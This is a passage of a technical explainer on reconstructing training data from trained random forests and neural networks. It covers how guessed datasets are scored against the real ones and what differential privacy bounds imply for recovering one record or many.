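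| Dataset | Yes/no attributes | Average time, 100 records | Largest training set | Average time, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 15 | 101 seconds | 1,500 | 2.0 hours |
| Adult (US census) | 20 | 196 seconds | 750 | 3.9 hours |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 22 | 165 seconds | 500 | 1.7 hours |

The error stayed at or very close to zero throughout. The solver's Python interface limited the sizes tested on the census and credit data because it couldn't pass on a problem larger than 2 gigabytes. On COMPAS, 1,500 records was the largest size that Ferry and colleagues tried. Running time grew roughly as the square of the number of records, even though the number of possible tables grows exponentially. Still, 1,500 records is small, and these results don't show that a whole training set of a million people could be recovered quickly from a forest.

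DRAFT uses the forest's counts rather than its accuracy, so it doesn't depend on overfitting the way the simplest membership test does. The forests trained on 100 COMPAS records were right 80% of the time on those records and 58% on new ones. With 1,500 records the figures were 70% and 65%, a much smaller gap, and DRAFT recovered both training sets.

Most forests, however, don't train every tree on all the records. By default, scikit-learn uses bootstrap sampling (bagging), in which each tree trains on 100 random draws, with replacement, from the 100 records. Some records appear two or three times in a tree's sample and about 37% don't appear at all, so a leaf count of 2 may mean two patients or one patient counted twice. DRAFT adds unknowns for how often each record appears in each tree, and looks for the table that makes the whole pattern of appearances most likely.

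With bootstrap sampling, DRAFT recovered around 90–95% of attribute values, and adding more trees did not lead to full recovery. Each record has 15 to 22 attributes, so an average row has roughly one or two wrong values, and far fewer than 95% of rows are completely right. The solver found no table within its five-hour limit for some of the largest forests, including four of the five 100-tree, full-depth forests on the credit data. Ferry and colleagues left those runs out of the averages.

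To find the source of the remaining error, they gave the solver the true records, had it work out the most likely appearances of each record in each tree, and then rebuilt the table from those appearances alone. The error fell close to zero, even though they counted any attribute the forest left undetermined as wrong. So the hard part is guessing which records went into which tree. They also found that knowing some columns in advance improved the guesses for the others, but knowing some complete records hardly helped with the remaining ones. They suggest this is because bootstrap sampling gives a weak form of differential privacy, which protects rows but not columns. Gorgé and colleagues later extended DRAFT to forests whose counts have noise added for differential privacy.

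Recovery is less exact for numerical attributes such as age or income, because a forest only narrows each value to an interval between two of its splits. DRAFT uses the midpoint of that interval as its estimate.

### Searching for inputs that explain a network's weights

A neural network has weights instead of counts, and each weight depends on all of the training data in a complicated way. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to write down this dependence for some networks. They considered classifiers with two classes. Given the list of all the weights $\theta$ and an input $x$, such a classifier outputs a number $\Phi(\theta; x)$ that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, so $y\,\Phi(\theta; x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The examples for which it is smallest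 come closest to being misclassified, and they are said to be on the margin.

Training can carry on long after the network gets every example right. Earlier theory shows that, for a certain class of networks, the direction of the weights then settles at a point that satisfies

$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 y_2 g_2 + \dots + \lambda_n y_n g_n, \qquad \text{with no } \lambda_i \text{ below } 0,$$

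where $\lambda_i$ is zero for every example that isn't on the margin. Each $g_i$ is a gradient, here the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the output on the input $x_i$. In other words, the finished weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the margin examples. An attacker with white-box access can compute this gradient for any input, so the unknowns are the $x_i$ and the $\lambda_i$, and there is one such equation for every weight.

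The attacker picks at least twice as many candidate images as the training set could contain, assigns each of the two labels to half of them, and starts them as random noise. An optimiser then adjusts the candidates and their $\lambda$ values until the right-hand side matches the weights as closely as possible. Penalties discourage negative $\lambda$ values and pixels outside the valid range. In a toy test with 20 points on a circle, 100 candidates were enough to recover all 20, with some noise.

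In their main experiments, Haim and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. They trained each network for a million passes over 500 images, either MNIST handwritten digits labelled odd or even, or CIFAR-10 photographs labelled animal or vehicle. The networks correctly classified 88.0% of new MNIST images and 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images. The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from each network.

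This result falls well short of recovering the whole training set. Examples away from the margin have $\lambda_i = 0$, so they drop out of the equation and the attack can't recover them. Haim and colleagues also ran 100 searches of 1,000 candidates each and picked the best results by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker would have 100,000 candidates, many of them noise, and no training images to compare them with. Recovery also got harder as the training set grew.

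Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several extensions of the method. Buzaglo and colleagues adapted it to more than two classes. Loo and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the entire training set from an extremely wide network if they also have its weights from before training. Tian and colleagues handle more realistic networks by simulating the training process. Kernel methods are an older family of models that predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reports an attack on them that needs only the model's answers, and tests it on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

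### How many parameters does it take?

To recover the whole training set rather than dozens of images, an attacker must recover $n$ records of $d$ numbers each, or $dn$ numbers in total, from the network's $p$ parameters. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, argue that this becomes possible when $p$ is much larger than $dn$. Fitting the labels takes far fewer parameters, about $n$, because each record has only one label.

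The theory covers random features models, which are two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting weights. The trained weights are always a combination of the $n$ feature vectors that the first layer produces from the training records. The attack looks for $n$ candidate inputs whose feature vectors can be combined to give the same weights. It measures the part of the weights that no combination of the candidates' feature vectors can produce, then adjusts the candidates by gradient descent to shrink that part to zero.

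Iurada and colleagues assume that $p$ is much larger than $dn$ and that the candidates' feature vectors can be combined to give the feature vector of every training record. They prove that each candidate is then close to some training record, and that for a training set of two records, the candidates can't both be copies of the same one. These results don't fully cover the attack, because the attacker has only the trained weights, which are one particular combination of the feature vectors, and not the separate vectors. Iurada and colleagues leave open whether matching the weights is always enough, and whether gradient descent can always find the match.

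In experiments, it was usually enough. With 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, $d$ is 3,072 and $dn$ is about 307,000. Models with about 100 or more parameters fitted all the labels, but the reconstruction error dropped only when $p$ reached the order of $dn$. At ten times $dn$, about 3.1 million parameters, all 100 recovered photographs looked the same as the originals. The attack also recovered 20 larger images from another random features model.

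For ordinary neural networks, Iurada and colleagues count only the parameters in the last layer. Two-layer networks and deeper residual networks, each trained on 10 images, showed a similar threshold, and the attack recovered all 100 training images from a two-layer network with about 1.2 million last-layer parameters. This version of the attack needs the last layer's weights from both before and after training, and published models don't normally include the earlier weights. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values inside the network with zero, some images came back as photographic negatives, which the error measure counts as successes. The attacker doesn't have to know $n$ exactly. Using too many candidates produced the full set plus duplicates, while using too few produced images blended together.

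Haim and colleagues' networks fit the pattern. Their CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million parameters, and its 500 training images had 500 × 3,072 ≈ 1.5 million pixel values. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, or about 154 million values, and most networks trained on it have fewer parameters than that. Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover a whole dataset when $p$ is far below $dn$, because so few parameters can't store that many numbers at fixed precision. Single records, especially unusual ones, may still be at risk in that case, and Balle and colleagues' informed attacker needs far fewer parameters to recover one missing record.

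A similar count applies to an attacker who sees a gradient during training, as can happen when several parties train a model together without pooling their data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) shows that a single gradient, computed on a batch of $B$ records at random weights, can be enough to recover the batch. The network must have at least $B(d+1)$ parameters, and the recovery guarantee also requires considerable width. The network doesn't have to memorise anything first, but this attacker sees much more than the finished model.

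### Different training sets that fit the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. Haim and colleagues said they had no proof that the solution to the equation behind their attack was unique. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is not: if the attacker has no prior knowledge about the data, infinitely many training sets satisfy the equation equally well.

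The proof uses the fact that, in a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient in the equation changes linearly with the input as long as the same neurons stay active. An attacker can therefore replace a training image $x$ with two images, $x + v$ and $x - v$, and give each half of the original $\lambda$. For example, a pixel value of 0.5 could become 0.4 in one image and 0.6 in the other. The $v$ terms cancel, so the equation still holds. Two images with the same label and the same active neurons can also be merged into a weighted average, which may be why many failed reconstructions look like blends of several training images.

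If the training images don't span the whole input space, splitting can place the two new images as far from the original as one likes. Some direction $v$ is then at right angles to all the training images. The first layer's weights are combinations of those images, so they are also at right angles to $v$, and moving an input along $v$ doesn't change the network's output. The new images therefore stay on the margin, and even an attacker who knew the margin's exact value couldn't tell them from the real ones. Any 500 images with 784 or 3,072 pixel values don't span the input space, because there are fewer images than dimensions. However, the theorem covers two-layer networks at an exact solution, while Haim and colleagues' networks had three layers and reached only approximate solutions.

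Refael and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 and ran the attack from starting points on spheres of different sizes. Every run ended with almost the same value of the attack's objective, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the real ones the more the starting radius differed from 1. They also repeated Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup after adding a constant to every pixel. With a constant of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a constant of 5 it failed completely.

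This means the weights alone did not determine the images in the earlier results. The attack also needed the range of valid pixel values, which it used for its starting points and penalties. But that range is public for photographs, so I don't think this is much comfort to anyone whose pictures are in a training set.

Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but concede that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model.

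They also argue that longer training makes a network safer, because the closer it gets to an exact solution, the further its training images can split. Haim and colleagues, however, got better reconstructions with longer training. Both can be true because longer training makes the equation more accurate, which helps an attacker who knows the pixel range, but also leaves more room for wrong solutions, which hurts an attacker who doesn't.

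Iurada and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their attack also uses prior knowledge. It assumes that every record has the same known length and rescales each candidate to that length after every step. Their theorem also requires a curved activation function. They show that with a linear activation, blends of training records fit as well as the records themselves.

Shen and colleagues show that, in two-layer networks that satisfy Haim and colleagues' equation exactly, what the weights reveal about the training images depends on the activation function. If the activation is linear, the weights determine only the weighted sum of the images. If it squares its input, they determine only a matrix of weighted sums of products of pairs of pixel values. If it raises its input to the third power or higher, the weights can determine every margin example, provided that the examples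 are linearly independent and of length 1 and the network is wide enough. Shen and colleagues call the required width moderate, but for a cubic activation and images with $d$ pixels, their condition requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons. For MNIST images that is 307,720, compared with 1,000 per layer in Haim and colleagues' networks.

Even a unique solution can be hard to find, because the search tends to stall. Shen and colleagues propose splitting a stalled candidate into two slightly different ones and continuing the search. For networks trained on 100 images, this improved 21 of the 25 best reconstructions on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 it did little for images that the attack had initially recovered badly.

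For a table like the clinic's, an attacker would have stronger prior knowledge than a pixel range. Every answer is 0 or 1, so the attacker could reject the two impossible patients produced by splitting a 1 into 0.9 and 1.1. A network trained on such a table might therefore be easier to attack than one trained on photographs. Haim and colleagues left tabular data to future work, and Iurada, Refael, Shen and their colleagues experimented only on images or synthetic points.

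## When does a guessed dataset count as a reconstruction?

An attack on the clinic's forest produces 100 guessed rows. The rows have no names and are in no particular order, so it isn't obvious which one to compare with Anna's record. Someone with the real table has to pair the guesses with the patients, measure how well they agree, and work out how much agreement a person could have reached without the model.

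### Pairing guesses with patients

Gorgé and colleagues score a guessed table the way Ferry and colleagues did for forests without noise. They count the answers on which each guessed row differs from each true row, which for yes/no data is the Manhattan distance. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the fewest total differences (a minimum-cost matching). The reconstruction error is the share of answers that differ between paired rows. The exact-match rate is the share of true records that match their paired guess on every answer.

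The pairing of guesses with patients has to be one-to-one. If each guess were matched to its nearest patient, an attacker who submitted Anna's row 100 times would have an error of zero.

Suppose the clinic had only three patients with five answers each, and two attackers guessed the whole table:

| Patient | True record | Guess by attacker A | Guess by attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 11101 | 11001 | 11101 |
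| Ben | 10010 | 10011 | 10010 |
| Carla | 00100 | 01100 | 01011 |

Attacker A gets one answer wrong for each patient, so its reconstruction error is 3/15, or 20%, and its exact-match rate is zero. Attacker B gets Anna and Ben exactly right and four of Carla's five answers wrong. Its error is higher, at 27%, but its exact-match rate is 67%. B's last row is closer to Anna's and Ben's records (three differences each) than to Carla's (four). But pairing it with Anna would mean pairing the correct copy of Anna's row with Carla, which would raise the total from four differences to six.

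Anna and Ben would surely rather face attacker A. Gorgé and colleagues report both the error rate and the share of perfect rows because, in many contexts, a few perfect records are a worse leak than many partial ones. With 15 answers per row, a 5% error rate could mean that 95% of the rows are perfect, or only about 46% if the errors are independent. Neither number measures what the attacker can use, because matching guessed rows to real ones requires the true table. Attacker B doesn't have that table and so can't tell that the third row is wrong.

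Both scores also treat all answers as equally important. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where a legible number plate may be a breach even if the background is wrong. They call the choice of error measure and success threshold a policy question that depends on the harm to the person involved.

### What could someone guess without the model?

An error of 20% means that 80% of the answers are right, which is only slightly better than random guessing on real data. Gorgé and colleagues averaged 100 random guesses at each of their datasets and got errors of 25% on the US census data, 21% on the criminal records and 26% on the credit data.

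These figures are far below 50% partly because of how forests store categories. A category such as region becomes a set of yes/no columns, one per region, and exactly one is yes. With ten regions, a wrong guess still gets eight of the ten columns right. A random guess therefore gets the region wrong 90% of the time, but only 18% of the columns wrong on average.

The matching also makes a random table look more accurate than it is. A random row disagrees with Anna's on an average of 7.5 of her 15 answers. But 576 of the 32,768 possible rows are within three answers of hers, so a list of 100 random rows will contain about two of them on average, and a list of 1,500 will contain about 26. The same error is therefore less impressive on a larger table.

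Even so, random guessing is a weak baseline, because it ignores what people know about the population. Suppose that 5% of people like the clinic's patients answer "no" to all 15 questions. A fresh sample of 100 people from this population will contain about five such rows, and so will the clinic's table. Pairing the two tables gives about four exact matches from this pattern alone, while a random table gets about 0.3 in total. An attack that recovers four records would therefore look more than ten times better than random guessing, even if it had learned nothing about these patients in particular.

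Gorgé and colleagues test whether a guess counts as a reconstruction by drawing 100 other tables of the same size from the same population and measuring the error between the guess and each of them. They then fit a bell curve to the 100 errors and calculate how often an error as low as the one on the real training set would arise by chance. If the guess fits the other tables as well as the real one, the attacker has learned only about the population. With only 100 samples, estimates of probabilities much below 1% depend on the bell curve being accurate in its tail.

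The exact-match rate should also be compared with the rate an attacker would achieve by luck. Gorgé and colleagues found typical records easier to recover than unusual ones, and attribute this to the limit that differential privacy puts on each person's influence. That may well be right, but an attacker is also more likely to match typical records by luck.

### A fixed baseline

Balle and colleagues turned the comparison with a guess made without the model into a definition for one unknown record. The informed attacker knows the other records, $D_-$, and has prior beliefs $\pi$ about the missing record $Z$. A guess succeeds if its error $\ell$ is at most a tolerance $\eta$. The attack $R$ turns the trained model into a guess, $\hat{z} = R(M(D_- \cup \{Z\}))$. A training procedure $M$ is $(\eta, \gamma)$-reconstruction-robust if, for every $D_-$ and every attack $R$,

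$$\Pr[\ell(Z, \hat{z}) \le \eta] \le \gamma,$$

where the chance comes from drawing $Z$ at random from $\pi$ and from the randomness in training.

The value of $\gamma$ means little by itself. Balle and colleagues compare it with $\kappa$, the success rate of the best single guess that ignores the model:

$$\kappa = \sup_{z_0} \Pr_{Z \sim \pi}[\ell(Z, z_0) \le \eta].$$

At the clinic, $\kappa$ is 5% if the all-"no" row is the most common one and the tolerance is zero. A $\gamma$ of 6% would be a small leak, and 60% would be a large one.

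Cummings and colleagues adapted the definition to an attacker who knows the population but none of the records, and who still submits only one guessed record. Since the attack has no particular target, they score the guess against either a random patient or the patient it fits best. The second score measures the risk to the most exposed person. The choice greatly changes the baseline. Always guessing the all-"no" row matches a random patient 5% of the time, but at least one of the 100 patients 99.4% of the time.

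A baseline that close to 100% leaves no room to detect an attack. Edith Cohen, Haim Kaplan and colleagues describe this problem in *Data Reconstruction: When You See It and When You Don't* (2024). They write the fixed-baseline approach in a general form, where $R(S, z) = 1$ means that the guess $z$ counts as a valid reconstruction of the dataset $S$, and $T$ is a fresh dataset from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

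$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D},\ z \sim A(M(S))}[R(S,z)=1] \le e^{\varepsilon} \sup_{z^*} \Pr_{T \sim \mathcal{D}}[R(T,z^*)=1] + \delta.$$

Suppose each picture in a training set is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2 and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen, and recovering any one picture counts as success. Almost every dataset contains the Mona Lisa, so always guessing "Mona Lisa" nearly always succeeds, and the right-hand side of the inequality is about 1 or more. No attacker can then violate the inequality, not even one who recovers a private citizen's photograph every time.

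One possible fix is to count a guess only if it would be valid for a fresh dataset with probability at most $\tau$. This rules out the Mona Lisa, but no single $\tau$ suits every case. If half of all datasets contain the painting, $\tau$ has to be below 1/2 to exclude it. But if the data are random bits and the attacker has to name one bit correctly, every guess is valid for a fresh dataset with probability 1/2, so a $\tau$ below 1/2 would exclude every attack.

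### The same guess on a fresh dataset

Edith Cohen and colleagues instead compare the attacker's guess with itself. They call a procedure Narcissus-resilient, after the figure in Greek myth who became obsessed with his own reflection, if for every attacker $A$

$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D},\ z \sim A(M(S))}[R(S,z)=1] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr_{S,T \sim \mathcal{D},\ z \sim A(M(S))}[R(T,z)=1] + \delta.$$

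On both sides of the inequality, the attacker sees a model trained on $S$ and produces a guess. On the right, the evaluator scores that guess against an unrelated dataset $T$. Someone who guesses the Mona Lisa succeeds equally often on both sides, so their success is not evidence of reconstruction. Suppose instead that an attack on the clinic always returns a real patient's row, and that only 1 person in 10,000 has such a row. The attack succeeds 100% of the time on the real table and about 1% of the time on a fresh table of 100 people. With $\delta = 0$, this violates the inequality for any $\varepsilon$ below about 4.6.

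Gorgé and colleagues' test with fresh samples follows the same logic, but it covers only one attack. No experiment can establish that a procedure is Narcissus-resilient, because that requires that no attack does much better on the real data than on fresh data.

Differential privacy and resistance to membership inference are both special cases of this definition, or of a close variant, for suitable choices of $R$ and of the datasets. Other choices give weaker protection. Edith Cohen and colleagues prove that a clinic could publish the exact share of its patients who smoke and still be resilient against an attacker who tries to guess one patient's answer. The clinic has to withhold the figure when it is very close to 0 or 1. If smoking were extremely rare and the published share were above zero, an attacker who guessed that a random patient smokes would be right far more often than one who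 guessed the same about a random stranger.

This weaker protection may fail after several publications. Suppose a table holds two random strings, $x$ and $y$, and the attacker wants $x$. Publishing $y$ reveals nothing about $x$, and neither does publishing the positions where the two strings differ, but anyone with both can work out $x$. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the budgets for each publication.

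### One model and one dataset

A real attacker usually has one finished model and may not know how the developer trained it. There may be no clear distribution from which to draw fresh datasets. Edith Cohen and colleagues call this case "extraction" and look for a way to tell whether a particular string $x$ is encoded in a particular model $y$.

It isn't enough that some program turns $y$ into $x$, because the program could ignore the model and have $x$ written into it. Nor is it enough that the program is shorter than $x$. A very short program can print "34" a thousand times without any model. Their criterion therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. An attack program $A$ extracts $x$ if it produces a valid guess from the model and is much shorter than any program that could produce one without the model. They measure the quality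 of the extraction as

$$1 - \frac{|A|}{K},$$

where $|A|$ is the length of the attack program and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that does without the model. A value close to 1 means a convincing extraction.

Haim and colleagues' attack on image classifiers does well on this measure. For that attack, Edith Cohen and colleagues define success as approximately recovering, say, 45 training images. Those images take up about 138,000 bytes uncompressed, and an attack program can be much shorter than that. But the clinic's table is only 1,500 bits, or about 188 bytes, so a program that simply prints it would be shorter than any realistic attack on the forest. Even a perfect reconstruction would therefore fail, so the criterion is a poor test for small tables.

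Nobody can compute $K$ in general. Researchers can run compression software on the recovered data and check that the compressed result is much longer than the attack program, but the software may miss a hidden pattern. Edith Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient checker can always tell a real extraction from a fake one.

An extraction can also be high-quality even if an outsider couldn't carry it out. In an attack on the image generator Imagen, researchers searched the training data for unusual pictures and then gave the model their captions. The final extraction program is very short, and some of the images that came back closely matched the originals. But the researchers needed the training data to know which captions to try.

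### What the attacker already knew

*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) refines Narcissus resiliency to account for the attacker's prior knowledge. All four researchers also worked on the original definition.

A clinic has a table of random yes/no answers from 100 patients, say 100 answers each. For each patient, it publishes whether answers 1 and 2 differ, whether answers 3 and 4 differ, and so on, for a total of 50 bits. Anyone who has a patient's full record can check whether its 50 bits were published, so membership inference is almost perfect. But an attacker who knows none of a patient's answers can't expect to guess noticeably more than half of them correctly. If an attacker is instead given a list of a million candidate records that includes all 100 patients, checking each candidate against the published bits identifies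 the whole table, with almost no risk of a false match. It is hard to say whether this counts as reconstructing the table or just looking it up.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that an attack should count as a reconstruction only if the attacker knew little about the recovered record beforehand. They measure this by surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the attacker would have given to the record. If Anna's row has a probability of 1/1,024 given the other records, its surprisal is 10 bits. The evaluator sets a fraction, such as one half, and at least that much of the surprisal, here 5 bits, must remain after accounting for the attacker's side information. If the attacker already knows 14 of Anna's answers and has to guess only one answer with two equally likely values, 1 bit remains, so this kind of attribute inference would not count.

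They also allow a looser standard for the fresh dataset than for the real one. Suppose success means an error below 20%, and a guess always has an error of 19.9% on the real dataset and 20.1% on fresh ones. The original definition counts this as total success on the real dataset and total failure on fresh ones, although the attacker has gained almost nothing. If the evaluator accepts errors up to 21% on fresh datasets, the guess succeeds on both.

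Kaplan and colleagues mainly dispute proofs that some learning tasks force a model to memorise its data. Several of these proofs rely on fingerprinting attacks, which detect whether a person contributed by comparing their record with published averages of many columns. They argue that these are membership inference attacks, because the attacker must already hold the record. On the type of data used in such proofs, they show that noise calibrated to each column separately is enough to prevent exact recovery of a record the attacker knew little about. The privacy budget for the whole release then grows with the number of columns and may be far too large to stop membership inference. The result covers one family of distributions, and they stress that their definition of reconstruction is not a definition of privacy, since an attacker may still learn sensitive facts.

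### One record or the whole table

| Definition | The attacker's success is compared with | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction robustness (Balle and colleagues) | the best fixed guess | one record, with all others known |
| Distributional version (Cummings and colleagues) | the best fixed guess | one record, with none known |
| Narcissus resiliency | the same guess on a fresh dataset | one record or a whole table |
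| Kolmogorov criterion | the shortest program without the model | one record or a whole table, if the data are large |
| Bayesian version with side information (Kaplan and colleagues) | the same guess on a fresh dataset | all or part of one record |

To apply Narcissus resiliency to a whole table, an evaluator can set $R(S, z) = 1$ when the matched reconstruction error is below some threshold, or when enough rows match exactly. The Bayesian version with side information doesn't allow this, so it wouldn't cover, for example, an attack that recovered every patient's first three answers.

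A fixed baseline works for a whole table if success means getting nearly every row right, because no table written down in advance will match 100 particular patients. It fails again when partial recovery counts. Suppose success means at least five exact matches. A guess that repeats the all-"no" row 100 times succeeds in about 56% of samples. An attack that recovers five rare records every time succeeds less than twice as often, so it satisfies the fixed-baseline inequality at an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.6. The same five rare rows would almost never all match a fresh table, so the attack violates Narcissus resiliency at that $\varepsilon$.

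## What does differential privacy promise about one record, and about all of them?

The definition of differential privacy compares how likely an output is with and without one person's record, and attackers aren't part of it. To work out what ε = 1 means for someone trying to guess Anna's answers, the clinic also needs the baseline, which is the attacker's probability of guessing right before seeing the model.

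### One unknown record

Suppose the clinic publishes a model $a$, and the attacker uses it to guess something about Anna. Call the baseline of that guess $p$. Some of the records that Anna might have would make the guess right, and the others would make it wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the guess is right, now that the attacker has seen $a$, is

$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid a] = \frac{p\,\Pr[a \mid \text{right}]}{p\,\Pr[a \mid \text{right}] + (1-p)\,\Pr[a \mid \text{wrong}]}.$$

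Swapping Anna's record for another one changes the probability of publishing $a$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. So $\Pr[a \mid \text{wrong}]$ is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times $\Pr[a \mid \text{right}]$, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid a] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p}.$$

The bound is easier to remember in terms of odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1. A model trained with a privacy budget of ε can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

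Swanberg and colleagues derive the bound this way, using the replace-one guarantee because switching between possible versions of Anna's record replaces one record with another. For membership, where Anna's record is either in the data or not, the same formula uses the add/remove ε. The table shows the highest success rate the bound allows for three targets. The last target is a complete record of 15 random bits, for which $p$ is 1/32,768.

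| Target | Baseline | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| An answer that 90% of people share | 90% | 90.9% | 96.1% | 99.93% | 99.9995% |
| A record of 15 random bits | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.008% | 0.45% | 40% |

At ε = 5, a model could in principle reveal almost for certain whether Anna was in the table, yet still give an attacker less than a 1 in 200 chance of guessing her whole record. The same guarantee covers both attacks. It lets the model multiply the attacker's chance of a correct guess by at most e^5, or about 148, and the chance of guessing a whole record is tiny to begin with. When most people share the same answer, an attacker might guess it correctly 96% of the time at ε = 1, but the model accounts for at most 6 percentage points of that.

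Earlier bounds were looser. *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe, 2024) traces the proven limits on a membership test's advantage, which is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Yeom and colleagues' original limit, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 0.7, because it is then above 1. Later work lowered it to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ and then to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. At ε = 1 the three limits are 1.72, 0.63 and 0.46, and the last agrees with the 73% in the table. For reconstruction, Balle and colleagues proved that an informed attacker succeeds with probability at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, where κ is the success rate of the best fixed guess. At ε = 1 this bound is nearly exact for a random record, but for a coin flip it is 136%, which rules nothing out.

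### Many records at once

A limit on Anna's risk doesn't by itself limit how many patients' records an attacker can recover at once. Each patient might be fairly safe on average while one unlucky training run exposes all 100. Swanberg and colleagues prove that a guarantee with δ = 0 rules this out under two conditions. The attacker's prior beliefs about the patients must be independent, so that learning Ben's record wouldn't change what the attacker believes about Anna's. The score must also add up patient by patient, so that whether Anna counts as recovered depends only on her record and the attacker's guesses.

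Let $p_i$ be the baseline for patient $i$. For every model $a$ that the clinic might publish,

$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ patients recovered} \mid a] \le \Pr[S_1 + \dots + S_n \ge v],$$

where the $S_i$ are independent coin flips, and $S_i$ is 1 with probability $\beta_i = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_i)$ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the attacker does no better than someone who gets a separate coin flip for each patient, weighted as generously as the single-record bound allows.

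The proof takes the patients one at a time. Even if the attacker knows the true records of patients 1 to 49, the baseline for patient 50 is still $p_{50}$, because the records are independent. Only the model can improve on that baseline, and the single-record bound limits the improvement, whatever the first 49 records are. So the attacker's success on patient 50 is at most a coin flip with probability $\beta_{50}$, even given the results for the first 49. Repeating this step for every patient gives the sum of coin flips.

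The argument comes from research on auditing, which tests whether a training procedure satisfies its claimed ε. Audits usually required training hundreds of models, some with a planted record and some without. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, instead train a single model. They plant many examples at once, flipping a coin to decide whether each one goes in, and the auditor guesses the flips. Under a guarantee of ε, the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than to get that many heads from the same number of coins, each landing heads with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. This is the theorem above with every baseline at 50%. If a developer claims ε = 1.1, the auditor should average at most about 75 correct guesses in 100. An auditor who gets 90 right can reject the claim, because that would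 happen less than once in a thousand runs if the claim were true. On an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 4, their audit showed that the true value was at least 1.8.

Real procedures often leak less about many people than the theorem allows. Suppose 100 people each flip a coin to decide whether to join a study, and the study publishes only a headcount, with noise for ε = 1. Someone who knows whether 99 of them joined can subtract those who did and make a decent guess about the remaining person. Someone who doesn't know who joined can only guess that everyone did or that no one did, depending on whether the count is above 50, and gets about 54 right, while the theorem allows 73. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points to the same problem in auditing, where one-run audits of certain algorithms don't seem to reach the true ε however much data they use.

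### Recovering 100 records

For the clinic's table, the expected number of recovered records is at most the sum of the $\beta_i$. If every answer is a random bit and the attacker makes one guess for each named patient, this bound is 100 × 0.000083, or 0.008 records, at ε = 1. It is 0.45 at ε = 5 and about 40 at ε = 10. The chance of getting all 100 right at ε = 10 is at most $0.402^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-40}$.

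These numbers don't apply to the forest attacks' reconstructions, which are lists of rows without names. If Anna counts as recovered when her row appears anywhere in a list of 100, the baseline is 100 times higher, at 0.3%. The expected number of recovered records is then at most 0.8 at ε = 1, 31 at ε = 5 and 98.5 at ε = 10. The limit on the chance of recovering the whole table at ε = 10 rises from $3 \times 10^{-40}$ to 23%. At this ε, the theorem guarantees almost no protection against an unordered reconstruction of records this short.

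Real answers are also far from uniformly random. Suppose that 90% of people answer "no" to each question, independently of their other answers. Then 21% of people answer "no" to every question, and 76% have one of the 100 most common rows. The table shows the maximum number of records, out of 100, that an attacker can expect to recover.

| Answers | Form of the guess | Without the model | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
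|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | one row per named patient | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.45 | 40 |
| Random | list of 100 rows | 0.3 | 0.8 | 31 | 98.5 |
| 90% "no" | one row per named patient | 21 | 41 | 97.5 | 99.98 |
| 90% "no" | list of 100 rows | 76 | 90 | 99.8 | 99.999 |

With skewed answers, the bound at ε = 1 allows 90 recovered records instead of 0.8, although the attacker could expect to recover 76 without the model. This count is generous because a single all-"no" row in the list counts for every patient who has that row. Pairing each guess with one patient would give a lower count, but the theorem doesn't directly apply to that pairing, because whether a guess is paired with Anna depends on everyone else's records. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit the reconstruction error. Swanberg and colleagues list scores that can't be written as a sum over people as an open problem.

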